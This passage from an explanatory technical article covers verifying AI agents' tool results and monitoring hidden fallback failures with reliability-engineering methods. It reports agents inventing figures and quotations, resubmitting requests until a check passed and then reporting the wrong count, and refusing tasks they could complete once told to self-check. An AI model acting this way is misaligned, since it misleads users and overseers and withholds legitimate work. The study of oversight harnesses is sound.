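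Agents rarely find this kind of error themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues had models from several companies make requests and answer the user. In 94 runs, the agent ended with an empty result because the request contained a value that wasn't accepted. The agent tried another value in 11 of these runs (12%) and never found one that worked. It told the user there were no matches in 41% of the 94 runs and invented a figure in 12%. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records.

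The API's description gave the agents only one example of the 18 department names that the service accepted. After the researchers added the full list to the machine-readable description, failures of this kind fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Anyone who writes tool descriptions for agents can make the same change. However, the 27 vendors are not a random sample, and the researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the vendors.

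They also found a mistake that comparing requests with each other cannot reveal. A car search listed its conditions as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, agents chose `used` in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. The filter worked correctly, so catching the mistake requires comparing the request with what the user wanted.

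### Who acts on a failed check

Detecting a wrong answer helps only if the agent then doesn't use it. To study this, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 tasks that involve counting records in a catalogue of 400. The catalogue returned only counts, and the planted faults were permanent, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, worked through the tasks:

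| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Added a warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Added a warning, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The agents responded to the warnings but still reported the number. In a test of an earlier version, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. Allowing agents to give no number made a large difference for some models and little for others. Without a check to supply evidence, this had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

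Blocking without evidence didn't work either. In another test, a second model judged each result, and the harness withheld those it flagged as suspect. When this judge had only the request and the reply, 70.8% of answers were wrong. When it also had the results of the extra requests, 6.1% were wrong. But when the harness passed on the better-informed judge's verdict as advice instead of withholding suspect results, 71.2% were wrong.

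The harness also has to hide the failed value from the agent. One variant accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible, and wrong answers reached 24.8% for one model. Agents often kept sending different requests until one passed, and reported that count even though it answered a different question.

Newer models had the same problem. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs on average, and in 0.5% with SilentGuard. A warning alone reduced the rate for one version, Sol, from 89.4% to 11.3%, but the other two still gave wrong answers more than half the time. When the researchers told the models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had begun refusing tasks they could have completed. The runs took place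 at the biotechnology company Genentech, which doesn't allow the researchers to release the logs.

Warnings have worked better elsewhere when they listed other tools the agent could use. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) added non-binding warnings to suspicious tool results in ToolMaze, a set of multi-step tasks with planted faults. Across four models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, but the improvement disappeared when the warnings no longer listed other tools. This is consistent with the catalogue results, where a warning that named other tools reduced wrong answers to 37.2%.

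Blocking an answer can also do harm if the check is unreliable. Kaynar and colleagues, whose experiments with failing tools came up earlier, first let a model veto answers it thought were invented. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. They then replaced most of the model's judgement with checks in code and gave the agent one chance to revise a rejected answer.

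SilentGuard withholds a value that breaks an exact invariant, but only adds a warning when a result breaks a rule learned from past replies, such as "this field is always positive". This division is sensible for other systems too, provided somebody has confirmed that the exact invariant holds for the data, including records with missing values.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In 95.8% of the catalogue runs with a planted fault, agents said they couldn't determine the count. The share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, partly because one of the faults broke the extra requests but left the original count correct.

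SilentGuard reduced correct answers by 14.0 percentage points and wrong answers by 72.3 points. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. The loss of correct answers is smaller when faults are less common. If a quarter of the requests met a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

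Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness compute the correct count by another route. This gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs with the faults they had designed it for. With the six new kinds of fault, it returned 102 wrong answers in 216 runs and marked 49 of them as verified. A user would have had less reason to question those 49 than the unmarked wrong answers.

The results were better on nine real APIs, where the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. With SilentGuard, wrong answers from the open models fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. For the GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%, and 90.4% were correct. The agents could recover because a correct request existed and the harness often gave them the list of valid names.

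The check against published parameter names produced nearly all of this gain and did as well by itself, so it is the one to install first. But it doesn't detect a bad value under a valid name. When the iNaturalist documentation gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with this check alone. The full system reduced wrong answers to 20.0% but gave correct ones only 2.9% of the time.

SilentGuard needs no extra calls to a language model. On the catalogue tasks with a fault, runs took an average of 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 seconds without a guard.

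### Recording which path produced the answer

Checking the answer doesn't reveal the damage while an alternative path is supplying the right answer. On the first day after the agent's edit, the shop's cache still supplies the right rate, although the live call is broken. To find the broken call without switching anything off, the reviewer needs a record of where the rate came from.

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe how such a record exposed a fault at the chipmaker Infineon. They were testing agents that look up components' technical specifications in datasheets. A Qwen model passed their accuracy test without opening any datasheets. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had also prevented it from calling tools. The model gave the right values anyway, presumably using its training data as the alternative path, and invented quotations to support them.

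A person found the fault by reading the log of tool calls, which was empty. The log was useful because the harness wrote it rather than the model. If the researchers had relied on the model's account of its sources, the invented quotations would have looked like evidence that the model had read the datasheet.

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules to find such cases automatically. One flags an answer if the agent never used a tool to look through the document. The other flags it if the agent looked through the document but never searched its text or extracted a table. The rules flagged all 50 runs in which the researchers had planted a fault and none of 207 normal runs. Flagging all 50 is weak evidence, because the researchers planted the faults by removing the same tools that the rules check for.

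The researchers left the tools working but made them return a decoy, the datasheet of an unrelated motor driver. In 50 runs with two models, the agents usually declined to answer, but the six answers they gave were all wrong. These answers satisfied both rules because the agents had opened, searched and read a document.

The record therefore has to identify the source as well as the tool. For a document, it could give the file's name, version and checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents). In the shop, it could give the rate service's address and the time of its reply, since a call labelled "live" could have gone to a test server that somebody forgot to disconnect.

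Ye and Lin also searched for each quotation in the datasheet the agent should have used. This flagged all 11 decoy runs that contained a quotation, including five in which the agent declined to answer. But an exact search also flags accurate paraphrases. In three audited runs of the company's own service, 17 of 84 extracted values could not be found in their documents, so a person would have had to check about one value in five.

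### Reading back after a write

When an agent changes data, the reply usually confirms only that the system accepted the request. A better check is to read the data back from the system of record, whose contents everyone treats as correct. If the agent has changed a product's price in the shop, the reviewer should query the database over a new connection. The product page may come from a cache, and the agent's program may still hold the new price in memory even if it never saved it.

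*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) recommends comparing every required field, because a new invoice can exist and still lack its amount. A read-back can also fail after a successful write if it reaches a replica that hasn't received the change yet. The paper's check can therefore return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false", in which case the program waits and reads again.

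An agent should read back the result of an action before retrying it, because a second payment or message often can't be undone. One simulation included a task to register a customer and send a single welcome message. When faults were most frequent, agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for agents that checked first. The simulation covered only two tasks, with 25 runs in each condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

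Reading back only the record the agent meant to change can miss side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. A database trigger, which is code that runs automatically after a change, also creates a notification that nobody approved. The read-back still passes because the invoice itself is correct.

Before making changes permanent, EffectMatch lists all the changes in the part of the database it covers, compares the list with what the application approved, and cancels everything if they differ. In tests on 12 business tasks, it rejected all 117 incorrect results from runs with planted faults, such as missing or altered changes, and saved all 36 correct results from runs without faults. A simpler system that cancelled the work only after a tool error accepted all 117 incorrect results.

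Many outside services don't let a program inspect a change before it takes effect. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, Zhang and colleagues read back five fields after a change, including the title and labels of a reported problem. This check detected all 40 titles that they had altered separately, but it couldn't show who had altered them and didn't restore the old ones. When the read-back was unavailable, the system blocked the next step instead of assuming the change had succeeded.

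Someone other than the agent has to specify the expected result. Suppose the agent is asked to pay invoice 4711 but types 4771. If it then looks up 4771, it will find that invoice marked as paid and report success. Zhang and colleagues call this self-attestation. The reviewer should take the invoice number from the original request, not from the agent's command or report.

### What makes a route independent

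A check is independent of a fault if the fault can't make the check agree with a wrong answer. In practice, this depends on what the two have in common. On the second day in the web shop, the page shows $120 for a 100-euro item. The reviewer could check it in several ways:

| Check | Price it gives | Result | What it shares with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the page in another browser | $120 | passes | everything on the server |
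| Call `usd_rate()` and multiply by 100 | $120 | passes | the exchange-rate function |
| Compare it with a new copy of the shop | $120 | passes | the broken call and the hard-coded rate |
| Use a rate published by a central bank | $108 | fails | the conversion formula |

A check can share a cache with the system it tests even if the two share no code. If the shop has cached a wrong rate of 10.8, a separately written monitor that reads its rate from the same cache will also calculate the item's price as $1,080 and miss the error.

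Shared assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose the agent switches to a new rate service that gives euros per dollar, but assumes it gives dollars per euro. The service returns 0.926, so the page converts €100 to $92.60. The agent then writes a test that downloads a fresh rate and multiplies it by 100. The test passes even though it uses neither the cache nor the hard-coded rate. A second model might misread the documentation in the same way. An old receipt showing that €100 cost about $108 would expose the mistake.

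The checks that Kaynar and colleagues put into code had a similar limit. For totals and averages, the code repeated the calculation using the rows the agent had retrieved. This catches arithmetic mistakes, but if the tool returned only half the table, the code and the agent will produce the same wrong total.

A fully independent source is sometimes unavailable or very limited. Ye and Lin used laboratory equipment to test the datasheets' claims, but could reach a definite verdict on only 2 of 37. The equipment included four barometers of the same model. Their readings could match and still all be wrong, and there was no trusted instrument to check them against.

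Independent sources also differ for harmless reasons. A central bank's daily rate won't exactly match a live one, so the shop has to allow some difference. With a limit of 2% either way, the check accepts anything from $105.84 to $110.16 when the true price is $108. It will catch the $120, but it will miss a fault that makes every price 1% too high.

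## How often to look for hidden faults after release

Suppose a reviewer has switched off each of the web shop's paths in turn and compared the price with an outside source. This shows that the paths worked that day, but they can break later. The password for the rate service may expire. The company running a backup service may change the format of its replies. A person or agent may also edit the code again, and will probably test the page while the live call is working.

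So the team has to repeat the tests. How often depends on how quickly the paths break, how often the system needs them and how much an outage costs. Engineers who maintain aircraft, chemical plants and disks have worked out methods for deciding how often to test.

### Equipment that waits for an emergency

Reliability-centred maintenance is a way of choosing the maintenance for each part of a machine according to what happens when that part fails. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), which applies the method to military aircraft, defines a hidden failure as one that the crew would not notice during their normal duties. For example, they would not notice a broken emergency system for lowering the wheels, because they normally use another system. The software equivalent of a hidden failure is a latent fault in an alternative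 path.

The remedy is a failure-finding task, a scheduled check for failures that have already happened, usually done by operating the equipment. The check limits how long a failure stays hidden but doesn't prevent it. In the guide's example, a device breaks 100 hours into a 500-hour period. If the crew check it only at the end, it has worked for 20% of the period. Checking every 250 hours raises this to 70%, and every 125 hours to 95%.

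Chemical plants use proof tests for the same purpose. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank with a control system that fills it and a separate safety system that closes a valve if the tank is about to overflow. If the safety system breaks, nothing happens until the control system breaks too. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes formulas for the average probability that such a system won't work when needed. A related standard for the process industry requires operators to base the frequency of their proof tests on this probability, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*

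Disks have a similar problem with latent sector errors, which are small unreadable areas that the system doesn't detect until it tries to read them. If this happens while it is rebuilding a failed disk from the copies on other disks, the data is lost. Many storage systems therefore scrub their disks, which means reading everything slowly in the background and repairing bad areas while another copy still exists. *An analysis of latent sector errors in disk drives* (2007) followed 1.53 million disks for 32 months. The later paper by Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them*, reports that 3.45% of those disks developed such errors, and that scrubbing found more than 60% of the errors before any program tried to read the data. The disks were usually scrubbed every two weeks.

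### The share of time a path is broken unnoticed

Suppose a path breaks at a steady average rate of *r* times a day. Someone tests it every *T* days and immediately repairs any fault. The chance that the path still works *t* days after a test is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to *T* gives the share of time the path is broken without anyone knowing:

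```
share = (1/T) × ∫ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt, from 0 to T
      = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)
```

If *rT* is small, a path is broken for about *rT*/2 of the time. The probability that it breaks during an interval is about *rT*, and when it does, it breaks halfway through on average and stays broken for the rest of the interval.

Say the shop's fallback breaks once every 200 days on average, so *r* is 0.005. The live call goes down four times a year, each time long enough for the shop to need the fallback. If the fallback is broken then, the page shows no prices.

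| Test every | Share of time the fallback is broken unnoticed | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25% | 0.01 |
| 4 days | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| 10 days | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| 30 days | 7.1% | 0.29 |
| 100 days | 21% | 0.85 |
| 365 days | 54% | 2.2 |

The shop needs to test about every four days to keep the share to 1%. The approximation *rT*/2 would give 25% for the 100-day interval instead of 21%. The Ministry of Defence's guide allows this approximation only for shares up to 5%.

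The last column overstates the number of outages for long test intervals, because an outage also reveals the broken fallback. If the team repairs the fallback after every outage, testing every 100 days leads to about 0.63 outages a year rather than 0.85. With no tests, there would be about 1.25 a year, and customers would find the faults.

With a test every 10 days, only about one test in 20 will find the fallback broken. The 2.5% in the table is already based on most tests passing. A team that sees a long run of passes may decide that testing is a waste of time, but stopping for that reason would repeat the mistake that the Alto's designers made with their memory chips.

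### Choosing an interval

A team can start from the number of outages it is willing to accept. In an example from a Ministry of Defence guide, a fleet of 50 combat aircraft flew 60,000 hours in four years. The normal system for lowering the wheels failed twice, or once every 30,000 hours. Tests of the emergency system found no failures, but the formula needs a number, so the guide assumes one failure in 60,000 hours.

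If both systems may fail together at most once in a million hours, the tests can be 2 × 30,000 × 60,000 / 1,000,000 = 3,600 flying hours apart. The guide also requires the emergency system to work 98% of the time, which shortens the interval to 2 × 60,000 × 0.02 = 2,400 hours.

If the shop accepted one outage in five years, or 1,825 days, the same calculation would give 2 × 91 × 200 / 1,825, or about 20 days. (The live call goes down once in 91 days.)

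Another method balances the cost of testing against the cost of an outage, using a formula from RCM Handbook's *Failure Finding Intervals*. If a test takes $20 worth of someone's time and an outage costs the shop $2,000, the cheapest interval is the square root of 2 × 200 × 91 × 20 / 2,000, or about 19 days. The shop then spends about $380 a year on tests and loses about the same to outages. If automation cuts the cost of a test to $1, the cheapest interval falls to about four days.

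Testing can also take a path out of service, so the calculation in Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis* includes the time lost to the test. If each test disabled the shop's fallback for 15 minutes, testing every two days would give the lowest possible unavailability, about 1%. Testing more often would increase it. Testing a separate copy avoids this downtime but can miss faults in the live system's settings.

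Few teams record how often their fallbacks break, so *r* is the hardest number to obtain. The Ministry of Defence's guide recommends using observed failures where possible, since equipment is rarely as reliable as its designers predicted. It also pools flying hours across the whole fleet, and a software team can pool records from similar paths in the same way. If a team tests 12 fallbacks for a year and finds six breaks, each fallback breaks about once every two years. A team with no history can assume one break in the time it has been watching and revise the interval later.

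### Tests that miss some faults

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault. A real test might make the live call return an error but never make it hang, so a missing time limit would stay hidden no matter how often the test ran.

A test's coverage is the proportion of faults it can find. According to the trade article *Safety*, engineers often overlook coverage and so make safety claims that are too optimistic. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula that separates the faults a test can find from those it can't. Faults the test can find stay hidden for half a test interval on average, but the others can stay hidden until the end of the equipment's life.

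Suppose the shop's 10-day test finds 90% of faults, and a more thorough yearly check finds the rest. The fallback is then broken unnoticed for about 11% of the time instead of 2.5%. Running the same test every day would only reduce that to about 9%. Improving the test would help much more than running it more often, and a good start would be to have it make the live call hang as well as fail.

If the team also needs two days on average to repair the fallback, the share of time it is unavailable rises by another percentage point. During those two days, though, the team knows about the problem and can postpone risky changes to the live call.

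### Faults that arrive in bursts

The formula also assumes that a path is equally likely to break on any day, but disk errors cluster in time. Schroeder and colleagues followed disks for a year after their first error, and in 55% to 85% of them, depending on the model, all the errors fell within the same two weeks. A single event, such as a scratch, probably caused most of the errors. The standard model, in which errors arrive independently at a steady rate, fitted the data badly.

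Software faults probably cluster too, because most paths break when somebody changes something, so it may be better to schedule tests by the number of changes than by days. Suppose one change in 500 breaks the shop's fallback. A team that makes 2.5 changes a day will break it once every 200 days on average, as in the example above. If the team starts using agents and makes 25 changes a day, it will break the fallback once every 20 days on average. With a test every 10 days, the fallback would then be broken 21% of the time, up from 2.5%. To get back to 2.5%, the team would have to test after every 25 changes, or once a day.

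The team should also test right after any edit that touches the path, regardless of the schedule. Expiry dates need a different approach because they are predictable. If a certificate lasts 90 days, the team can set an alarm for two weeks before it expires, then check that the renewal worked.

Bursts also affect which order of testing works best. A standard scrub reads a disk from beginning to end. Staggered scrubbing divides the disk into regions, reads a small piece of each, then returns for the next piece of each. If it finds an error, it immediately examines that whole region. In simulations based on the disk records, this reduced the average time to find an error by 10% to 20% for scrub intervals of one to two weeks, without more frequent scrubs. Adding only a search around each error to the standard scrub barely helped, because the scrub would have reached that area soon anyway.

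The advantage of staggered scrubbing shrank to between 2% and 5% when Schroeder and colleagues assumed that errors were unrelated in time. But faults from an agent's edits are likely to be related. If an agent has changed 80 error handlers in eight parts of a program, a reviewer with time for only eight tests should test one handler in each part, then test the other handlers in any part where one fails.

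### One edit that breaks several paths

A second fallback should make the shop much safer. Suppose it has two, each of which breaks once in 200 days on average, and it tests both every 10 days. If they break independently, both are broken at once only about 0.08% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single fallback.

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts meant to back each other up. The usual model adds one number, β, the proportion of failures that affect all the parts together. If β is 10%, the shop's two fallbacks are both broken about 0.32% of the time, nearly four times as long as if they only failed independently. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, three sensors monitor a process and at least two have to work. With β at 10%, common causes account for about 87% of that system's unavailability.

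An agent can raise β considerably. Suppose someone asks it to replace an old logging function throughout the shop's code, and it gets the new function's name wrong. Both fallbacks log a message before returning a rate, so both now crash. The page still works because the live call doesn't use that function. If every break were like this, β would be 100%, and the second fallback would add no protection. The tool in Wu's system did this kind of damage when it put the same faulty line into eight scripts, although those scripts were not backups for one another.

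If the edit also breaks the live call, prices will disappear as soon as the cached rate expires. Testing every 10 days would be too late, so the team would have to test right after the edit.

*Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, distinguishes root causes from coupling factors. In the shop, the root cause is the wrong name, and the coupling factor is that one agent applied it to both fallbacks in a single edit. A team can't prevent every wrong name, but it can ask the agent to change one fallback, test it with the live call off, and only then change the other. This adds one test and delays the edit by a few minutes.

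Staggering the tests also helps. Suppose the shop tests each fallback every 10 days, starting with one on day 0 and the other on day 5. The time that both are broken through independent faults falls by more than a third. The team also finds a fault that both fallbacks share within 5 days instead of 10, provided it tests the other fallback as soon as one fails its test. For larger systems, the 61508 Association, an industry group, has produced a workbook that covers staggered tests, common causes and faults that an incomplete test misses. *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2023) explains the workbook.

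One path's failure can also cause another to fail. When a disk fails, the system reads its partner heavily to make a new copy, and the extra load makes the partner more likely to fail too. Similarly, a fallback may pass a test with one request and then fail under the whole site's traffic. The outage rates in the table don't include this effect, because they were calculated as if the fallback were no more likely to fail when the live call is down than at any other time.

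### What outside monitoring cannot detect

Many teams rely on a program that loads a page every minute and raises an alarm if the page doesn't load. In *Why Must Systems Be Operated?*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, explains why this isn't enough for a system with redundancy. He contrasts such systems with a teacup, which either works or doesn't. A pair of disks holding the same data has three states: both work, one works, or neither does. The first two look the same from outside, so an external monitor reports a problem only after the data is gone.

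The same can happen with a group of web servers behind a load balancer, a program that sends visitors only to servers that pass its health checks. The servers fail one by one, but the site stays up until the remaining ones are overloaded or the last one fails. Brooker argues that teams which plan maintenance only from visible failures will spend too little on it, because the visible failure rate can stay at zero while the redundancy runs out.

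In the shop, even a correct price doesn't show an outside monitor how many paths are left. The program itself has to record that.

### Setting alarms between tests

The most useful sign of a broken primary path is how often a fallback replaces it. Suppose a larger shop makes 10,000 live calls a day for many currencies, and about 20 fail on a normal day. If the failures are independent, the daily count will exceed 34 by chance only about once in two years, so 34 is a reasonable limit. If an agent breaks the live call completely, the count will pass that limit within about five minutes.

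A smaller fault takes longer to show up. If an edit breaks the call for one rarely used currency and adds 10 failures a day, the count will pass 34 on only about one day in five. Separate counts for each currency would expose the fault sooner, but they would also cause more false alarms. With 50 counters that each give a false alarm once in two years, the team gets one about every two weeks. Investigating them at 20 minutes each would take only about nine hours a year. The bigger danger is that people stop reading the alarms and no longer notice when the fallback is being used.

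Failures often come in groups, for example when the rate service is unreliable for an hour, so a calculated limit will usually be too low. The team can instead look at the past three months and set the limit just above the worst day that needed no repair. It should first confirm that the live call was working properly during those months. Otherwise, failures from an existing fault will be counted as normal.

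Counting failures doesn't work well for the small shop, because it keeps each exchange rate for 24 hours and makes only about one live call a day. Watching the age of the newest live rate works better. If the page has regular visitors, that age normally stays close to 24 hours or less. In the version of the code that refuses rates older than 72 hours, an alarm at 26 hours would leave the team 46 hours to repair the live call before the page stopped showing prices in dollars.

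Amazon also sets alarms on how often its programs retry failed requests. A successful retry hides a failure just as a fallback does, and a service can go for months without needing many retries. Recording how often each path's first attempt succeeds would reveal a path that now works only on the second try.

None of these signals reveals a broken alternative that nobody is using, so the program has to run it on purpose now and then. For instance, on every hundredth page view it could also calculate the price with the hard-coded rate, record whether the calculation worked, and discard the result. On a busy site, this shortens the time between tests from days to minutes with almost no extra computation. This method is unsuitable for a path that charges a card or sends a message, unless the provider offers a test mode.

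Brooker adds that automation becomes part of the system and needs maintenance like everything else. If the scheduled test of the fallback stops running, it reports no faults and triggers no alarm. Each run should therefore record when it finished, and a program on another machine should raise an alarm if the latest record is more than two intervals old. Someone should also break the live call on a test copy a few times a year to confirm that the alarm reaches a person.
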